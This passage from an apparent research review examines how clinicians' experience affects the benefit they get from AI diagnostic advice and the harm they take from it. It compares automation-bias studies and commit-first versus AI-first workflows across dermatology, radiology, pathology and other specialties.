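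Göndöcs and Dörfler list each participant's years of experience and preferred role for AI. The 11 who saw AI as a tool averaged 14 years in the profession, and the six who saw it as an assistant or colleague averaged fewer than four. If each member of one group is paired with each member of the other, the person who wanted a tool had more experience in 62 of the 66 pairs. The three who wanted a colleague had between one and three years of experience.

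This seems to contradict the reported pattern. Using AI as a colleague, which resembles the hypothesis-testing design from the forearm experiment, appealed to beginners. The most experienced dermatologists wanted software that would carry out a defined task and report the result. Göndöcs and Dörfler suggest that a colleague is particularly useful to doctors who are not confident in their diagnosis. That fits the novices in the COPD experiment, who had a diagnosis but doubted it, better than it fits the idea that beginners want the software to make the diagnosis for them.

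The categories are loose, though. Göndöcs and Dörfler illustrate each of the three roles by quoting a dermatologist, but their table lists each of these dermatologists under a role other than the one the quotation illustrates. The label "tool" also doesn't specify a level of automation, since a tool could supply a finished diagnosis or a single measurement. None of the 17 had used AI with patients, and 11 worked at a clinic where the interviewer was operational director. Göndöcs and Dörfler consider the sample too small for statistical analysis. The contrast is large enough to be worth testing, but it concerns how dermatologists imagine AI rather than which program they would keep after using it.

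### Responsibility and the wish to contest results

All 17 dermatologists, including two residents, said that the physician must take responsibility and make the final decision. Since beginners and experts share this belief, it can't explain why they would want different amounts of control. How much responsibility they carry may still differ, because a senior doctor often has to answer for other people's decisions too. To separate the effect of responsibility from that of skill, researchers would have to compare doctors who sign the final report with equally skilled doctors who don't.

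Interviews with experienced specialists suggest how responsibility might affect what doctors want from software. For *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven imaging experts at Lausanne University Hospital, all of whom treated cancer patients and did research. One radiation oncologist wanted the software to use features that a doctor can explain to a patient. A diagnosis alone, even a correct one, would not give him anything to explain. He could relate measures of a tumour's texture to how uneven the tumour is, but he struggled to connect the more abstract features in deep-learning papers with anything in the body.

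Other experts wanted to be able to contest the software's results, which in practice meant comparing them with their own. A radiologist with 24 years' experience said she didn't believe in any tool she had not tested on her own patients. She had trusted a breast cancer imaging technique that worked well in Europe, then found that it failed in Asia. She was comfortable using AI as a further check on her own assessment, but found it hard to accept an answer that contradicted her. This would be expected if experts mainly use advice to test a diagnosis.

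But the radiologist can contest a program without controlling each of its steps. She could run a fully automated program on 200 old cases, compare its answers with the known diagnoses, and learn a good deal about its reliability without seeing any intermediate results. If it did well, she might want less control over new cases. One dermatologist Göndöcs and Dörfler interviewed expected to rely more on AI the longer it gave good predictions. Verma and colleagues, by contrast, argue that supervision will continue even after trust has grown, because of liability and hospital procedures. They interviewed no novices, so their study shows what some experts want but not whether beginners want it less.

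### One clinician, different tasks

The clearest support for the task explanation comes from clinicians who want both kinds of design. In the Finnish interviews in *Bridging perspectives*, one health professional refused to let AI make decisions whose logic clinicians couldn't follow, but also said, "I would love that the AI would do all the dirty work." Experience can't explain this difference, because the same person wanted both things. Three of the four health professionals in that study wanted AI to handle routine tasks.

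Experienced specialists elsewhere were just as willing to give up repetitive work. The Lausanne experts described seeing 40 to 50 patients a day, with each scan producing about 2,000 images, and one director called part of the job "very repetitive". A dermatologist with ten years' experience wanted AI to scan a patient's whole body and point out potentially dangerous moles. These experts would accept a high level of automation for searching and measuring but would keep the decision for themselves. A single rating of how much automation they want for "diagnosis and treatment", like the one in the forearm experiment, would average these two preferences, so readers couldn't see either one.

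The harm a mistake could do also seems to matter, so the same doctor might want different amounts of control depending on what the software has found. One of the dermatologists said that if AI classified a mole as a melanoma and she disagreed, she would remove it anyway to be safe. Removing a harmless mole does much less damage than leaving a cancer, so she could act on that result without settling who was right. If the AI classified a suspicious mole as harmless, she would have far more reason to examine how it had reached that conclusion.

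A survey from outside medicine also found that preferences vary with the task. For *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) asked 217 people who worked on data science and machine learning at a multinational IT company how much automation they wanted at each of ten stages of their work, from gathering requirements to using the model's results in decisions. Respondents used a five-level scale that ended in full automation. Their preferred level varied significantly with both the stage and their role. Wang and colleagues conclude that users' needs do not justify automating the whole process.

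As in the clinical interviews, people wanted different amounts of automation at different stages, and demand for full automation was weak, even in a profession that builds such software. Data workers also have tedious tasks, comparable to the clinicians' measurements. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that low-level activities such as adjusting data take up as much as 80% of data workers' time.

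The survey offers much less support for the idea that experts want steps and novices want answers. A data engineer and a manager who commissions a model could each be a beginner or a veteran, and their preferences could differ because they do different work. Similarly, the nurses and doctors using AICare may have behaved differently for reasons unrelated to experience. Data workers can also usually rerun an analysis that goes wrong, but a doctor may not get a second chance to catch a melanoma, so responsibility for the result could matter more in medicine than the survey suggests.

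## Who is helped by automated advice, and who is misled?

Clinicians may diagnose badly with the design they like best. The Lübeck experiment included too few wrong recommendations to show whom bad advice misleads. Larger studies have compared how correct and incorrect advice affects people with different levels of expertise. Most gave participants a finished answer, sometimes with reasons, so they show the effects of automated advice in general rather than the effects of giving users steps they can correct.

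### Lay people, students and primary care doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, describes two experiments. In the first, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI, which was right on ten of the 12.

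Each participant received one of four kinds of support, chosen at random. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a large language model. The table shows how far each kind of support changed accuracy, in percentage points:

| Support | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
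|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Of the types of support, written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Average accuracy still rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same size with a less accurate AI, written explanations would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

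That calculation gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. The AI mainly helped participants recognise harmless moles, on which they improved by about 11 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall gain of six points implies an improvement of only about one point on those.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. The doctors' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the four kinds of support.

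In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This fits the idea that experts and novices use advice for different purposes. But these doctors' own diagnoses were right for only about one photograph in nine, so they had few correct answers to lose. If they did about as badly on the photographs that the AI got wrong, following its advice every time would have lowered their accuracy on those photographs by only about 12 points, whereas the lay participants could have lost much more.

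The doctors also left a lot of good advice unused. Copying the AI's answer every time would have put the right disease first in about 79% of cases, but the doctors put it first in 33%. The right disease was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so they seem to have often added the AI's suggestion to the list without ranking it first. This caution would protect them from wrong advice, but it would also often keep them from ranking the right disease first when the AI had identified it.

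Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task's difficulty. They called participants "deferential" if those participants were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, deferential participants were about seven percentage points more common among the students than among the doctors (p = 0.037). Expertise in skin disease had a separate effect of similar size. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, resilience to bad advice "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but a comparison of students with doctors is too coarse to establish that.

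The definition of deference is also too broad. It includes people who would have misdiagnosed those photographs without any AI, so some of the students may have lacked knowledge rather than deferred to the software. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential lay participants had been less accurate from the start (65.8% against 72.5%), because less able people are more likely to get the difficult photographs wrong whether or not they defer.

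The doctors were more resistant in some experimental conditions than in others. With written explanations, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's suggestion before making a diagnosis than among those who made a diagnosis first.

### Who gains from correct advice

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022) reports a randomised trial in South Korea that tested AI on real patients rather than stored photographs. Four dermatology residents and four trainees from outside dermatology examined 576 patients with suspicious skin lesions. Each patient was randomly assigned to be examined with or without AI assistance. Overall, the trainees' first diagnosis was correct for 53.9% of patients examined with AI and 43.8% of those examined without it (p = 0.019).

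The whole gain came from the trainees outside dermatology, who were right 54.7% of the time with AI and 30.7% without it. The trial found no significant effect on the dermatology residents. The reported totals imply that the residents were right for about 53% of patients with AI and 56% without it, so AI brought the other trainees up to about the residents' level.

These residents were in their first year of residency, and the other trainees were interns in their first year after qualifying, according to Kim's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*, which includes the trial. A little training in the specialty was apparently enough to remove the measurable benefit, although with only four doctors in each group, individual differences could matter a lot. The AI offered five possible diagnoses and a score for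 the risk of malignancy. It had not been trained on 30 of the 83 conditions that the patients turned out to have, and such gaps would often occur in a real clinic. When its top three suggestions were all wrong, the trainees' accuracy fell by 12.2%.

Novices have more to gain partly because they make more mistakes that the software can correct. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study of 652 physicians in which a modern AI model outperformed less experienced clinicians but not the experts. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that doctors with more than ten years' experience of examining skin through a dermatoscope were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the model. Such experts can still benefit from the AI, but only if they recognise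 when it is right and they are wrong. A beginner who is much less accurate than the AI would do better on average by copying it.

An earlier experiment on knee injuries suggests that skill at the task matters more here than seniority. Forty clinicians judged from 200 MRI scans whether a ligament was torn, once with AI and once without it, two weeks apart:

| Group | Years of experience after residency | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
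|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts | 5–10 | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Sports medicine trainees | 1–3 | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians | 5–10 | 79.0% | 95.5% |

The other orthopaedic clinicians had practised as long as the experts but had no systematic training in sports medicine. They gained 16.5 points, far more than the trainees, who were junior to them but better at this task. If seniority determined the gain, the trainees should have gained the most.

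Other research on skin cancer also often finds larger gains for less expert users. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, found that AI raised clinicians' sensitivity from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Clinicians at every experience level benefited, and those outside dermatology benefited most. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective clinical study in which physicians' accuracy rose from 74.1% to 86.4%, and the less experienced dermatologists improved most. Evidence from real care is less common. Of the 33 studies in their review, 20 took place under experimental conditions.

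*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for detecting a collapsed lung, is one exception. Emergency medicine specialists gained 42.6 points on subtle cases, and the researchers conclude that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard" against missing them. Emergency specialists are not radiologists, though, and may have had less skill at reading faint signs on an image despite a lot of clinical experience.

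People with very little expertise can also have trouble using good advice. A study of 2,345 members of the US public compared web searches with an AI tool that suggested possible skin conditions. Lutton (2026) reports that participants named the right condition 22.8% of the time with the AI and 7.9% without it. A third group, which saw suggestions from a panel of dermatologists, named the right condition 36.2% of the time. According to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), participants gained more when the AI's suggestions matched those of dermatologists. Better advice evidently helps, but untrained people may still be unable to choose the right condition from a good list.

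### Experience as partial protection

The best-known evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experts comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

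| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was correct, experience made almost no difference to accuracy. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half the mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the experiment measured reactions to a simulated AI, so its figures don't translate directly to practice. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

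Dratsch and colleagues compared correct advice with wrong advice, rather than with no advice. The 60-point gap for the inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions, the harm of wrong ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

A later experiment on children's ear infections included the missing comparison. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians. Participants first diagnosed them unaided, then saw them again in a different order with suggestions from a made-up AI, which was right for 18 and wrong for three. The table gives accuracy without and then with the suggestions:

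| Clinical experience | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Here the less experienced did not clearly gain more from advice. Correct advice raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points in every group, and the students gained the least. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced physicians lost the most points (20, against 18 for the students) because they had more right answers to lose. But the students lost a larger share of their accuracy, about half, compared with just over a third for the most experienced physicians. The most experienced were still the most accurate group when the advice was wrong.

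Experience helped doctors' final accuracy, which matters most to patients. The number of right answers doctors gave up is a better measure of how far software undermines their skill. Both measures are consistent with experience partly protecting doctors from wrong advice, and the mammography experiment also found that experience weakened the effect of such advice without removing it.

When participants in the ear study had the right diagnosis and the AI agreed, they still changed to a wrong one 9% of the time, which shows that two readings of the same image can differ for reasons unrelated to the advice. A second look can also improve a diagnosis. In an earlier study of skin lesions described by Kim, trainees with AI improved from 46.5% to 58.3%, while trainees who only reviewed their photographs went from 46.1% to 51.8%. This second gain was not statistically significant, but it was about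 half the size of the apparent effect of AI. Experiments that measure the same people before and after advice can therefore overstate its effect unless another group takes a second look without it.

### Scepticism and expert judgement

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether experts resist bad advice because they have a lower opinion of AI. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who were less expert at reading chest X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

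Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The supposed source did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Both groups diagnosed more accurately with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, radiologists by about 40% and the other physicians by about 38%. The radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice therefore did not make them less likely to follow it, which suggests that experts who complain about software will not necessarily catch its mistakes.

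Skill at reading X-rays offered some protection. Two cases came with inaccurate advice, and 28% of the radiologists got both wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 1 in 70 experiments. But because more than a quarter of the radiologists were wrong both times, a hospital cannot assume that a specialist's review will reliably remove errors. As with the skin images, some of these physicians might have missed the diagnosis even without the advice.

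Dermatologists can also abandon correct diagnoses when AI gives them wrong advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, 12 board-certified dermatologists judged whether images showed melanomas or harmless moles, and AI raised their accuracy from 65.0% to 73.6%. But in the roughly one in ten cases where the dermatologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time.

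More recent evidence comes from pathologists, who examine tissue samples. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. The percentage matters because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the estimates with AI at least two weeks later. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

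The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but it was less helpful around the 25% threshold that one genetic test requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved to the AI's side of that threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of the assisted estimates, which is the rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report.

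The risk of being misled when the AI was wrong must be higher than 7%, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. But an expert who estimated 27% one week might well have said 23% two weeks later without seeing any advice. No group repeated the task unaided, so it isn't clear how many of the 38 reversals the AI caused.

Rosbach and colleagues also studied anchoring, in which a piece of information pulls a person's judgement towards it. They fitted a statistical model that predicts an expert's final estimate from their original estimate and the AI's:

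final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%. Ignoring the constant, the model predicts a final estimate of about 29%, which is on the other side of the threshold. When the experts had only ten seconds, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Time pressure did not increase the number of misled judgements, but it raised their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points.

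Giving weight to advice can be rational, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either one. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, although by less, which is worrying. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by about 0.18 between under five and over 15 years. That is substantial compared with the average reliance of 0.51, but far too small to eliminate reliance. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience, so the study is much better evidence that experts are susceptible than that beginners are more susceptible.

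### Claims of immunity

In one recent study, experience seemed to protect clinicians completely from wrong advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to decide from medical records whether children had autism. For two of their four cases, software highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time. Fully trained clinicians were right 66.67% of the time, more often than when the suggestion was right (56.25%).

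These percentages are based on very few decisions. The reported totals fit only if the trainees made four decisions with wrong suggestions, all incorrect, and the trained clinicians made six, four of them correct. The interaction between training and the correctness of the software was statistically significant (p = 0.031), so the difference is worth testing in a larger study. But the trained clinicians still got two of the six wrong, which doesn't suggest they are immune to wrong suggestions, and they may have done better because those cases were easier for them.

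Training in AI doesn't fully protect physicians from bad advice either. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those given advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Because all the participants had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm.

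### How much depends on the task

Together, the studies suggest that novices usually gain more from correct advice and often lose more from wrong advice, and that expertise reduces the risk of being misled but doesn't remove it. The results also depend on the task and the software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

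The knee and ear experiments provide a striking contrast. In both, the researchers recorded what participants had diagnosed without AI, so it is possible to see how often they gave way when the AI disagreed with them:

| Experiment | Accepted the AI's correction when they had been wrong | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knee ligaments | 97% | 24% |
| Ear infections | 51% | 54% |

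The knee clinicians were good at distinguishing right from wrong advice. The participants in the ear study followed both about equally often, so their accuracy rose mainly because the AI was usually right. The rate at which wrong advice prevailed differed by 30 percentage points between the two experiments, which is more than many of the differences between novices and experts.

Several things could explain the difference. The knee clinicians were more accurate to begin with, at 87% against 64%. They were also taught what the AI's confidence meant and shown examples of its mistakes. The eardrums that the AI got wrong were unusually difficult, which gave participants little basis for rejecting its advice. On their own, participants diagnosed only 41% of these eardrums correctly, compared with 67% of the others.

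Even in the knee experiment, wrong advice led to 132 of the 290 errors that clinicians made in the round with AI. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them, so asking users whether they can resist bad advice cannot replace testing them with it.

For some tasks, the software's accuracy also depends on the user's skill. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators performed ultrasound scans on the same five patients with AI assistance. The accuracy of their biopsy recommendations was 69.8% before the AI's advice and 69.2% after it. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% between operators, because each gave it different images to analyse. Five patients are too few to establish much about thyroid scans in general, but the experiment shows why beginners may not get the benefit found in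 studies that use stored, well-chosen images. A beginner who captures a poor image can get worse advice from the AI, and is also the least able to notice that it is worse.

Wrong advice can also affect clinicians' recommendations more than their ratings of the images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, breast-imaging residents rated images and recommended what to do next while seeing an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Misleading estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their ratings, but they did reduce the accuracy of their recommendations. Residents changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly. A wrong rating with the right recommendation occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

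## Do stepwise workflows lead to better diagnoses?

In a stepwise workflow, clinicians can commit to a diagnosis before seeing the computer's output, ask for its help, or correct its intermediate results. Researchers comparing workflows have tested committing first most thoroughly. They have hardly tested correcting intermediate results, the kind of step experts reportedly prefer.

### Committing to a diagnosis first

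A commit-first workflow should protect clinicians' judgement from the software's influence. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

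The doctors used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, 43 doctors wrote down their answers, then pasted them into the program along with the case. The program gave its own assessment and a table comparing it with theirs, and the doctors could then revise their answers. In the other group, 27 doctors saw the program's assessment before they answered.

The doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who committed first scored 82%. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 2 points in favour of committing first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). This was one of several comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory, but the trial does not support the idea that committing first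 improves decisions.

The doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's assessment initially scored 75%, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of their seven-point improvement may have come from looking at the case again. After the doctors saw the AI's assessment, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

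The participants were 39 residents and 31 fully qualified doctors. Years of experience did not significantly affect their scores. Everett and colleagues don't report whether residents and qualified doctors did better with different orders, so the trial doesn't show whether committing first suits experts more than novices. Nearly all participants would use the program in their daily work (96% of the AI-first group and 95% of the commit-first group).

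The order affected the AI as well as the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's assessment included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had, even though its instructions were to disregard the doctor's answers. A second opinion that repeats the first can't correct it, so this may explain part of the AI-first group's advantage. Developers could avoid the problem by having the program complete its assessment before it receives the doctor's. Image-analysis programs that never receive the clinician's diagnosis don't have this problem.

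### The same comparison with medical images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to look for prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first round, the radiologists made a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then finalised their answer. In the second round, at least 30 days later, they saw the prediction from the start. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists were right 62.5% of the time by themselves, 65.7% when they saw the prediction after making a diagnosis, and 64.7% when they saw it from the start. The one-point difference between the two orders was not significant. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists in either round, at 70%.

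Other factors could have affected this comparison of the two orders. Before the second round, the radiologists learned how accurate they and the AI had been in the first, which could have changed how they used the AI. They also all did the rounds in the same sequence. Five described their experience with prostate MRI as advanced or expert and two as intermediate, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the two groups' results.

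In an earlier experiment, reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the X-ray, and the other eight saw them after recording provisional findings. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% for the group that saw the AI's results from the start and 90% for the group that recorded findings first. Both groups had a median of nine years' experience, which makes the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't break down accuracy by experience.

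Only one of the studies comparing the two orders reports results for readers with different amounts of experience, and it had just three readers. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*, asked these radiologists to assess 500 breast lesions on ultrasound. The table shows each radiologist's AUC, on which 1 is a perfect score:

| Radiologist's experience | Without AI | AI after committing | AI from the start |
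|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5 years | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Over 10 years | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Over 20 years | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

All three radiologists improved significantly when they saw the AI's assessment from the start, but none did when they had to commit to their own assessment first. The difference between the two workflows was smallest for the least experienced radiologist, but with only one person at each experience level, this could easily reflect individual differences. The radiologists also did the commit-first round before the other, so practice may have helped them in the later round. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker.

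Barinov and colleagues suggest why the order mattered more here than in older research on CAD. Those studies mostly tested detection software, which marks suspicious spots. A radiologist who has already searched the image can add the marked spots to their own list. Software that gives a diagnosis may contradict a conclusion the radiologist has already reached, and the radiologist then has to choose between the two.

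### Extra time and attachment to a first diagnosis

One objection to committing first is that it takes longer. Another is that clinicians may become attached to their first diagnosis, so that the workflow protects their mistakes along with their good judgement. The studies that timed participants give some support to the objection about time:

| Study | Accuracy or score: committing first | Accuracy or score: AI from the start | Time per case: committing first | Time per case: AI from the start |
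|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 82% | 85% | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | 65.7% | 64.7% | 145 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 90% | 91% | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

The times for prostate scans are medians, and the others are averages. The 57-second difference in the trial with written cases was not significant, but six doctors in the commit-first group had not followed the instructions for every case. Without them, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. With the prostate scans, committing first took 29 seconds longer, but by the later round the radiologists had more practice and had already seen all the scans in this comparison.

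The veterinary radiologists who committed first took no longer than the other group, but they felt the AI was slower to work with. When asked whether the AI had made them faster, they rated it 2.5 out of 7, while the other group rated it 4.2. They also found it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Clinicians may resent going back to an X-ray they have just finished, even when this takes little time. If so, commit-first workflows could be unpopular for reasons that have little to do with their effect on accuracy.

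The evidence that clinicians stick to their first diagnosis is stronger. In the first round of the prostate study, the AI contradicted the radiologists' initial diagnosis 181 times and was right 109 times. The radiologists accepted only 29 of those 109 corrections (27%). They also gave up a correct diagnosis in eight of the 72 cases in which the AI was wrong (11%). They ended up right in 93 of the 181 cases, compared with 72 if they had never changed their minds and 109 if they had always followed the AI.

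These radiologists therefore resisted the AI's corrections as well as its mistakes. In the knee experiment, clinicians had accepted 97% of the AI's corrections. But committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction may not be the main reason for the difference. When the radiologists saw the prediction from the start, they agreed with it only slightly more often (78.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% after committing). They also rated the AI's accuracy at only 2.4 out of 5 after the first round, and radiologists who distrust a program can disregard its answer whether they see it before or after committing.

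In the veterinary experiment, the order had a clearer effect on reliance. The program flagged a finding if it was at least 60% confident. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who recorded their own findings first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The flag therefore seems to have influenced this second group less. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements, and did so in 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI.

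Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice reduced both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. On the findings that experts could judge most reliably, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its advice first were right 96% of the time, versus 94% for those who committed first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If these differences held with other software, showing the AI's advice first would give better results on average as long as the AI was right more than about two-thirds of the time. The differences are small and uncertain, but they help explain why committing first rarely improves overall accuracy when the AI is good.

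Average accuracy may be the wrong goal if some mistakes are much worse than others. The AI's flags influenced the veterinary radiologists mainly on findings that were not urgent. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 67% of the critical findings it flagged, and those who committed to their own findings first reported 65%. This suggests they were already judging the most dangerous conditions for themselves. In the dermatology experiment with primary care doctors, by contrast, diagnosing first seemed to protect doctors from wrong advice that came with a written explanation.

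Clinicians can also lose a lot of accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI support had the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, versus 37.2% without it. The AI rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. But the model alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians missed many diagnoses that it had found.

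### Similar cases instead of an answer

Software can also respond to a clinician's first diagnosis without giving one of its own. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues tested this in *Never tell me the odds* with 16 orthopaedists, who looked for fractured vertebrae on 18 X-rays. After each orthopaedist made a diagnosis, the program showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two had the same diagnosis as the orthopaedist's and one had the opposite. The orthopaedist could then reconsider.

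Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the change was not significant. The orthopaedists changed only 16 of their 288 decisions, correcting 11 mistakes and introducing five. If changes were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without seeing similar cases, and none that saw the AI's diagnosis, so it can't show whether similar cases were better than a second look or the AI's diagnosis.

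Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the six residents did, even though the residents rated the similar cases as significantly more useful (p = 0.010). The residents had less room to improve because they started with higher accuracy (83%, compared with 76% for the specialists). They also spent about 15% longer on the task, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest that they may have tried harder. Even so, the ratings would have been a poor guide to which group should have the help.

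### Asking the software about one location

Giving help only on request can keep the software from interrupting clinicians with false alarms. Two Dutch experiments tested this with mammograms. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, readers could click on a suspicious area to see whether the CAD program had marked it. If it had, the program outlined the area and showed a score for how likely it was to be cancer, while keeping its other marks hidden.

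Nine people read 120 mammograms with and without this help. Four were screening radiologists, and the other five were not radiologists but had been trained to read mammograms. Forty of the mammograms showed cancers that the original screening had missed. The table shows how many cancers the readers located at false-alarm rates below 10%. It also shows what would have happened if a formula had averaged the readers' own scores with the program's:

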